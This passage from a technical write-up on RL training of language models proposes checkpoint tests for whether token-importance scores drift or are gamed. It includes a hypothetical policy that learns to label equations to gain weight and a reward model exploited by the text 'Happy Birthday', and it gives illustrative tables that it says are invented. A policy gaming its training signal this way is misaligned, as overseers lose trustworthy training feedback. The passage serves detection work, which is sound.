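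This supports part of the warning, since distorted weights can apparently push a policy toward behavior that wasn't rewarded. But clipping isn't an importance score, and the policy didn't learn to write text that received more weight.

### A test to repeat during training

The most direct way to catch any of these failures is to repeat the original validation at regular checkpoints:

1. Have the current policy solve a fixed set of problems, and draw 200 steps at random from its responses. Choosing steps by their scores would hide whatever the score misses.
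2. Compute the proxy for each step exactly as training does.
3. Generate 50 continuations that keep the step and 50 that replace it, and compare their success rates.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the proxy and the size of the effect, allowing for position in the response.

In step 4, noise makes every effect look larger than it is. One solution is to split the continuations into two halves, estimate the effect in each, and multiply the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so the product averages to the true squared effect. Comparing the halves also shows how reliable the measurement is. As the policy improves, fewer steps may change the outcome, which can lower the reliability and therefore the measured correlation, even if the score is just as good. If reliability drops from 0.50 to 0.20, a score whose true correlation with influence is 0.70 will have its measured correlation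 fall from 0.49 to 0.31.

The numbers below are invented, and they assume that reliability stays constant.

| Training step | Sound score | Drifting score | Gamed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 600 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

With 200 steps per checkpoint, each correlation has a standard error of up to 0.07. The drifting score's fall to 0.38 could easily be chance, while its fall to 0.12 is about four standard errors. By then the test has clearly rejected both the drifting score and the gamed one, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Distinguishing them takes further measurements, whose results here are also invented. The gamed policy is the one that labels its equations.

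| Measurement | Step 0 | Drifting score, step 600 | Gamed score, step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on new responses | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Agreement on responses saved from step 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Agreement in a run that computes the score but doesn't use it | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Average weight in correct responses minus incorrect ones | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Responses that label equations | 10% | 12% | 70% |

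Testing the score on saved responses from earlier in training shows whether the problem lies in the new text. If the score still works on those responses when their effects are remeasured with the current policy, something about the new responses makes it fail. This doesn't prove gaming, because the policy might have adopted a new style for good reasons, and the score might fail on that style.

The run that computes the score without using it is more informative, because agreement will fall there too if the policy would have drifted anyway. If agreement falls only when the score sets the weights, the weights caused the drop. The two runs should be compared at the same accuracy, since weights that only speed up learning would also make ordinary drift happen sooner.

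The remaining question is whether the weights reinforce the new habit of writing labels even though it doesn't help the policy. The widening gap between correct and incorrect responses is evidence that they reinforce it. To test whether the habit helps, one could stop the policy from writing labels and see whether accuracy falls. Switching to uniform weights and waiting for the labels to disappear would be a weaker test, because a useless but harmless habit may persist if nothing in training discourages it.

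The basic check requires 20,000 continuations. If responses average 2,000 tokens and continuations average 1,000, it generates 20 million tokens. Dong and colleagues generate 2,048 responses per training step, or about 4 million tokens at the same length, so each check would equal about five of their steps. Running it every 100 steps would add about 5% more generation. The run with the unused score roughly doubles the experiment's computation, and it makes sense only after the basic check has failed. Concentration measures and the gap in weights between correct and incorrect responses take almost no extra computation, so a training run can record them at every step.

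### Frozen scorers and detached weights

Attention scores usually come from the current policy. Li, Dong and colleagues compute attention with a separate copy of the model, which they update whenever the policy changes. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) computes attention inside the training loop, using the middle third of the layers to find the tokens that carry information to the answer. Scores computed in these ways reflect the current policy, but every training step also changes the model that produces them.

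A frozen scorer, which can be a copy of the starting policy or a different model, doesn't change as the policy trains. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), for example, divides a reward among tokens according to the reward model's attention. Training the policy can't directly alter a frozen scorer's attention patterns, but it can change the text that the scorer reads. The process reward model in *Stop Summation* failed in this way when the policy began to write "Happy Birthday".

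A frozen score also goes out of date as the policy changes. In the egg problem, the starting policy writes "multiply" with probability 0.60, which gives an entropy of 0.67. Once the policy has learned to write it 99% of the time, the entropy is 0.06, but the frozen score is still 0.67. This error does little harm, because the gradient for a token shrinks as its probability approaches 1. The opposite error is worse, because if the policy becomes uncertain at a position where the starting policy was confident, a frozen mask discards the update when there is something to learn there.

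Running a live scorer and a frozen one on the same text helps show why scores change. If only the live score changes, the policy's internal computation has changed, whereas a change in both means the text has changed. Periodically replacing the frozen copy limits how outdated it gets, but each replacement is effectively a new score and needs its own validation.

Detaching the weights, which blocks gradients through the score, protects against a narrower problem. The update then acts only by changing token probabilities, so it doesn't reinforce a change in attention that raises the score but doesn't change those probabilities. Such a change can still arise as a side effect or through another part of the loss. In CompPO, the value network reads the policy's internal states, and the paper doesn't specify whether training that network also changes the policy's layers. Detaching also doesn't help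 with the equation labels, because they gain through ordinary updates to the probability of text.

Sampling tokens by score with the Horvitz–Thompson correction would remove that incentive, because the average update wouldn't depend on the scores. But the scores could then no longer give any token extra emphasis.
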